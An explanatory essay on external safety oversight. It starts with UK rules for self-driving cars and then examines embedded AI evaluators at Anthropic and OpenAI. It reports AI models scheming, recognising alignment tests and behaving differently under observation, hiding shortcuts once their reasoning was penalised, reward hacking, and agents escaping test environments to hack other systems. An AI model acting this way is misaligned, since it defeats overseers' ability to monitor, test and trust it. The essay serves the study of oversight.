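Some respondents wanted a numerical safety target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department replies that early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met such a target. If careful drivers cause one serious injury every 10 million miles, testers would need about 30 million miles without one to be 95 per cent confident that a vehicle does no worse. A trial of 12 cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would take 50 years to cover that distance, but a fleet of 1,000 could do it in about seven months. The department's objection is therefore strong when a company first applies but much weaker a few years later.

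The department also rejects a standard above "careful and competent". It says that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and that exceeding the requirements of a draft United Nations regulation would delay vehicles that could save lives. It proposes to judge vehicles by their behaviour, assuming that those that behave like careful drivers will be as safe.

Driving examiners similarly assume that a learner who deals sensibly with one cyclist will probably do the same with the next, and they are usually right. Software can pass the same test and then fail in a way no human would, and the department expects these vehicles to bring different risks. Behaviour is a reasonable basis for the first authorisations, but injury figures should count for more as fleets grow. The minister must publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform, which could include injury figures.

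Most of the performance evidence the department cites comes from one American company, Waymo. Waymo reports that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its vehicles had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. On the invented figures above, a vehicle 85 per cent safer than the average would crash less than a third as often as a careful driver. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found a similarly large advantage, but it also used Waymo's data. The department accepts that other companies' vehicles, or future ones in Britain, may do less well.

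In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that these results would carry over to London's complex roads. It heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there and questioned the companies' safety claims. The draft principles would require any comparison with human drivers to use comparable places and British drivers, so American figures alone shouldn't be enough.

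Dependence on companies' data is harder to avoid. The Act's offences make it risky for a company to lie to the minister, but they don't give the minister independent measurements. Police and hospital records could provide a separate count of injuries but not of near misses, which are more common and would reveal a fault sooner.

### London's taxis and people on foot

The government had promised driverless taxis in London by spring 2026 (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*). The part of the Act that allows permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May. On 3 September, Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in 12 cars, all with a driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed them as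 ordinary private hire cars. The driver must therefore be ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving. Wayve calls the service autonomous, but its drivers still have to do the monitoring that the Act would relieve them of.

None of the three groups planning driverless services in London had applied for a permit by mid-October (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*). On 1 November, EconoTimes reported that Uber and Wayve's cars still had drivers (*Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*, 2026).

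A passenger who distrusts these cars can order a different one, but a pedestrian like Daniel can't choose which cars are on the road. Roads could also become safer on average without becoming safer for him. If injuries to people in cars fell from 100 to 60 while injuries to pedestrians rose from 20 to 30, the total would fall from 120 to 90. The draft principles say that vehicles should avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to one group of road users, but they don't define the word. Yearly injury figures for each group would at least show whether pedestrians were worse off.

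Pedestrians in London come closest to having a choice through TfL, which must consent before the government can permit a driverless taxi service there. If TfL doesn't answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the Act treats it as having consented. Christine Calderato, TfL's strategy director, told the committee that TfL has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". In a YouGov poll for the committee, 42 per cent of Londoners opposed introducing these taxis and 29 per cent supported it.

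The committee wants TfL to issue and withdraw the permits itself, and to limit fleet sizes. The case for this is strongest on local matters such as congestion and the number of taxis. A software fault affects every city where the cars operate, so the power to suspend a vehicle for safety reasons is better held nationally, as long as TfL can report what it sees on its streets and get an answer.

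## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Britain's transport minister will be able to demand safety information from the company behind a self-driving car, but the companies that develop the most advanced AI models have mostly decided themselves which outsiders see such information. In late 2026 two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let specialists from other organisations work on their premises, examine material the public can't see and publish their conclusions. Everyone else must depend on these embedded evaluators' reports to judge how risky the companies' models are.

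In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first commitment to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged the same, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Why work inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers in pursuit of goals they didn't intend. Companies use their models internally long before releasing them, and a scheming model could already do harm then, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's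 procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Testing only the finished model can't reveal a gap in the monitoring, just as testing only Omar's triage tool would reveal nothing about the nurses.

Another reason Anthropic uses outside evaluators is that it can't publish everything that bears on safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows it to evaluators, who give the public their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. The public then depends on the evaluators in the way Hardwig described.

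### The terms of access

The evaluators at Anthropic are six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions, only in categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the company's terms let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of the categories.

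OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, which it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- **Apollo Research** will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
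- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will study how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.
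- **Goodfire**, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use.

Three of these five arrangements have terms detailed enough to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, by Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended in 2027 |
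| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their developers | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
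| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether a redaction seems justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and thinks the partners are credible, but he argues that these terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had pledged. Transluce, one of the evaluators, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

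The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in the table. Apollo argued for working inside companies because some of the worst risks arise while a model is still internal, but Transluce can't publish results about those models. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the standing to act on them. So if Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its developers, it can tell the committee but not the public.

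Unusually, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects readers from rumour and OpenAI from careless remarks. But an employee may be the only source for the fact that managers ignored a warning, and OpenAI would be reluctant to confirm that. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

OpenAI can also ask for time to fix what outside assessors find before they publish it, under principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible if an evaluator discovers a way to break into OpenAI's systems, because publishing at once would help attackers. It is harder to justify if the evaluator finds that OpenAI skipped one of its own safety checks, since nobody outside could exploit that.

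Money is less of a problem for Transluce and METR than for most auditors. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing, equipment and desks. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments. So neither organisation has the dependence on a paying client that was Laux's main worry about auditors. But both need access, which a company can withhold as easily as a fee.

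### The first reports

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. The larger one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a commercial reason but also a respectable safety reason for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast.

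METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

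Most people will learn of an outside evaluator's report through the press. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the finding that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago, and attributes it to an independent monitoring group. A reader who remembers only that sentence has the group's word for the finding but not the evidence behind it, much as with a certification seal.

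Redaction doesn't always matter this much. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A likely reason for the difference is that a company's methods for speeding up its research are among its most valuable secrets.

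For the second November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public version of Anthropic's risk report with a private one and other confidential data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning capability threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. An outsider who read only the public version would have had much less information to judge whether they had.

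### When a model suspects a test

A trustworthy evaluation has to establish how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, which evaluators couldn't observe even with complete access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which typically gives a model an opportunity to misbehave and records whether it does.

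A driver who has spotted a speed camera tells us little about how fast they usually drive. The same problem can make a large number of good test results worth very little. If a model behaves well in all of $n$ independent tests that fairly represent its use, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 tests, this limit is 0.3 per cent. Suppose the model suspected it might be in a test in 960 of them, and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves at other times. Only the other 40 are informative, so the limit rises to about 7 per cent. If the model were suspicious in the same proportion of tests, testers would need 25,000 tests to bring the limit back to 0.3 per cent.

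This calculation is pessimistic in one way, because a model can consider that it is in a test and then decide that it probably isn't, or behave as it would have anyway. But it may be optimistic in another, because the 40 tests that aroused no suspicion may have been the ones with the least temptation, and a model can suspect something without writing it down. Apollo Research takes the problem seriously partly because its earlier work with OpenAI, cited in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave.

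Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a capable model may still recognise them as tests. Embedded evaluators can also read records of models doing real work. Apollo will examine internal use at OpenAI, and METR will sample records from training. As Jacovi and colleagues found with deployment data, nobody controls which situations arise in such records or labels the misconduct. A deceptive model may also behave well for weeks before a suitable occasion to misbehave arises. Still, these records are the best available check on whether good behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary work, and hardly any outsiders could see them before.

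### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators value this reasoning because it seems to show why a model did something, which is called process in the operator model. The four companies in METR's assessment of internal AI agents let METR see the reasoning in raw form, and OpenAI has agreed to give Transluce the same kind of access.

Training can spoil this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty may have taught the model to take fewer shortcuts, but it also taught it to stop mentioning some of them.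 Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

An evaluator who saw only the finished model's reasoning would have overestimated how much the model had improved. With access to the training records, the evaluator might have found the penalty and trusted the reasoning less. Evaluators need to know how a company trained a model to judge how far to believe what it writes, which is a good argument for giving them access to training records and enough time to read them. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity directly, can provide some independent evidence, but so far it gives only a partial view.

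The Google result also matters for Apollo's assessment because the four claims aren't independent. If the reasoning behind subversion isn't detectable, finding no trace of it in tests or internal use proves much less about the other three claims. Apollo would do well to settle the claim about detectability first.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant checks a company's books against established rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught their models to do well on those tests. On this view, an evaluator's verdict is an expert's opinion in a young science, and other experts should be able to see the evidence and debate it.

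To make the task more definite, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This helps because a specific claim can turn out to be false, but it doesn't supply the missing methods. Apollo could disprove the claim that models haven't attempted subversion by finding one attempt, but couldn't prove it with any number of harmless transcripts. Cotra's objection therefore applies mostly to reassuring reports, since the immaturity of the science gives a developer little defence when an evaluator finds a clear case of misbehaviour.

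### Dependence on the host

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff, isn't really independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors.

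The complaint about social ties has some force, but few people have the skills to do this work, and many of them know one another. METR has a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose those it can't remove. Its published disagreements with Anthropic are better evidence of its independence, since readers would have no reason to trust an evaluator that approved everything. One disagreement was the finding about the early-warning threshold. Another concerned an earlier Anthropic risk report, which METR reviewed in the spring. METR (2026) then published its original review alongside an updated one and stated that it expected the company to revise the public report.

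These disagreements were over models whose risk METR considered low, so little was at stake for Anthropic. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR found a danger serious enough to hold up an important release. Anthropic would have a strong motive to dispute the finding, and METR would have to consider whether insisting on it might end its access.

Six people can also read only a small part of what a large AI company produces. This limits their ability to rule out problems more than their ability to find them. Short exercises by one or two outsiders have found gaps in how companies monitor their own AI agents, and practice has changed since. There is reason to expect that six people with broader access would find more.

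Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, and they report to an authority that can penalise it. Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, and OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team in advance. If a company obstructed its evaluators, they could announce that they had lost access, and journalists would ask why. This protects against an abrupt expulsion, but less so against a company quietly choosing a more agreeable evaluator when a pilot ends.

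Readers also can't repeat an evaluator's work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. One remedy is for a company to show the same confidential evidence to a second evaluator, who reaches a conclusion before reading the first one's. The public could then see whether the two teams agreed without seeing the evidence. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the second team should come from another organization, or the two assessments may share a mistake.

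### Powers that a company can't decline

European law goes further than any of these agreements. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

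A company therefore can't choose the Commission as its evaluator or dismiss it. The Commission can also act on what it learns, while METR and Transluce can only publish their findings and hope that someone else acts on them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that as of 4 December the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

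Legal powers don't solve every problem, though. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, which would put the testing of unreleased models outside the Commission's authority (The Next Web described the dispute in October). If they are right, the voluntary agreements cover the period before release better than the law does. The Commission also needs people who can interpret what a company hands over, and models will be just as likely to detect a test when a public authority runs it. METR already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, so the voluntary and legal systems rely partly on the same few experts.

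Governments could combine the two approaches by giving evaluators a legal right to work inside the companies, public funding, and a duty to report serious dangers to a regulator. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. Much will depend on whether a company could still choose its evaluators and end their access.
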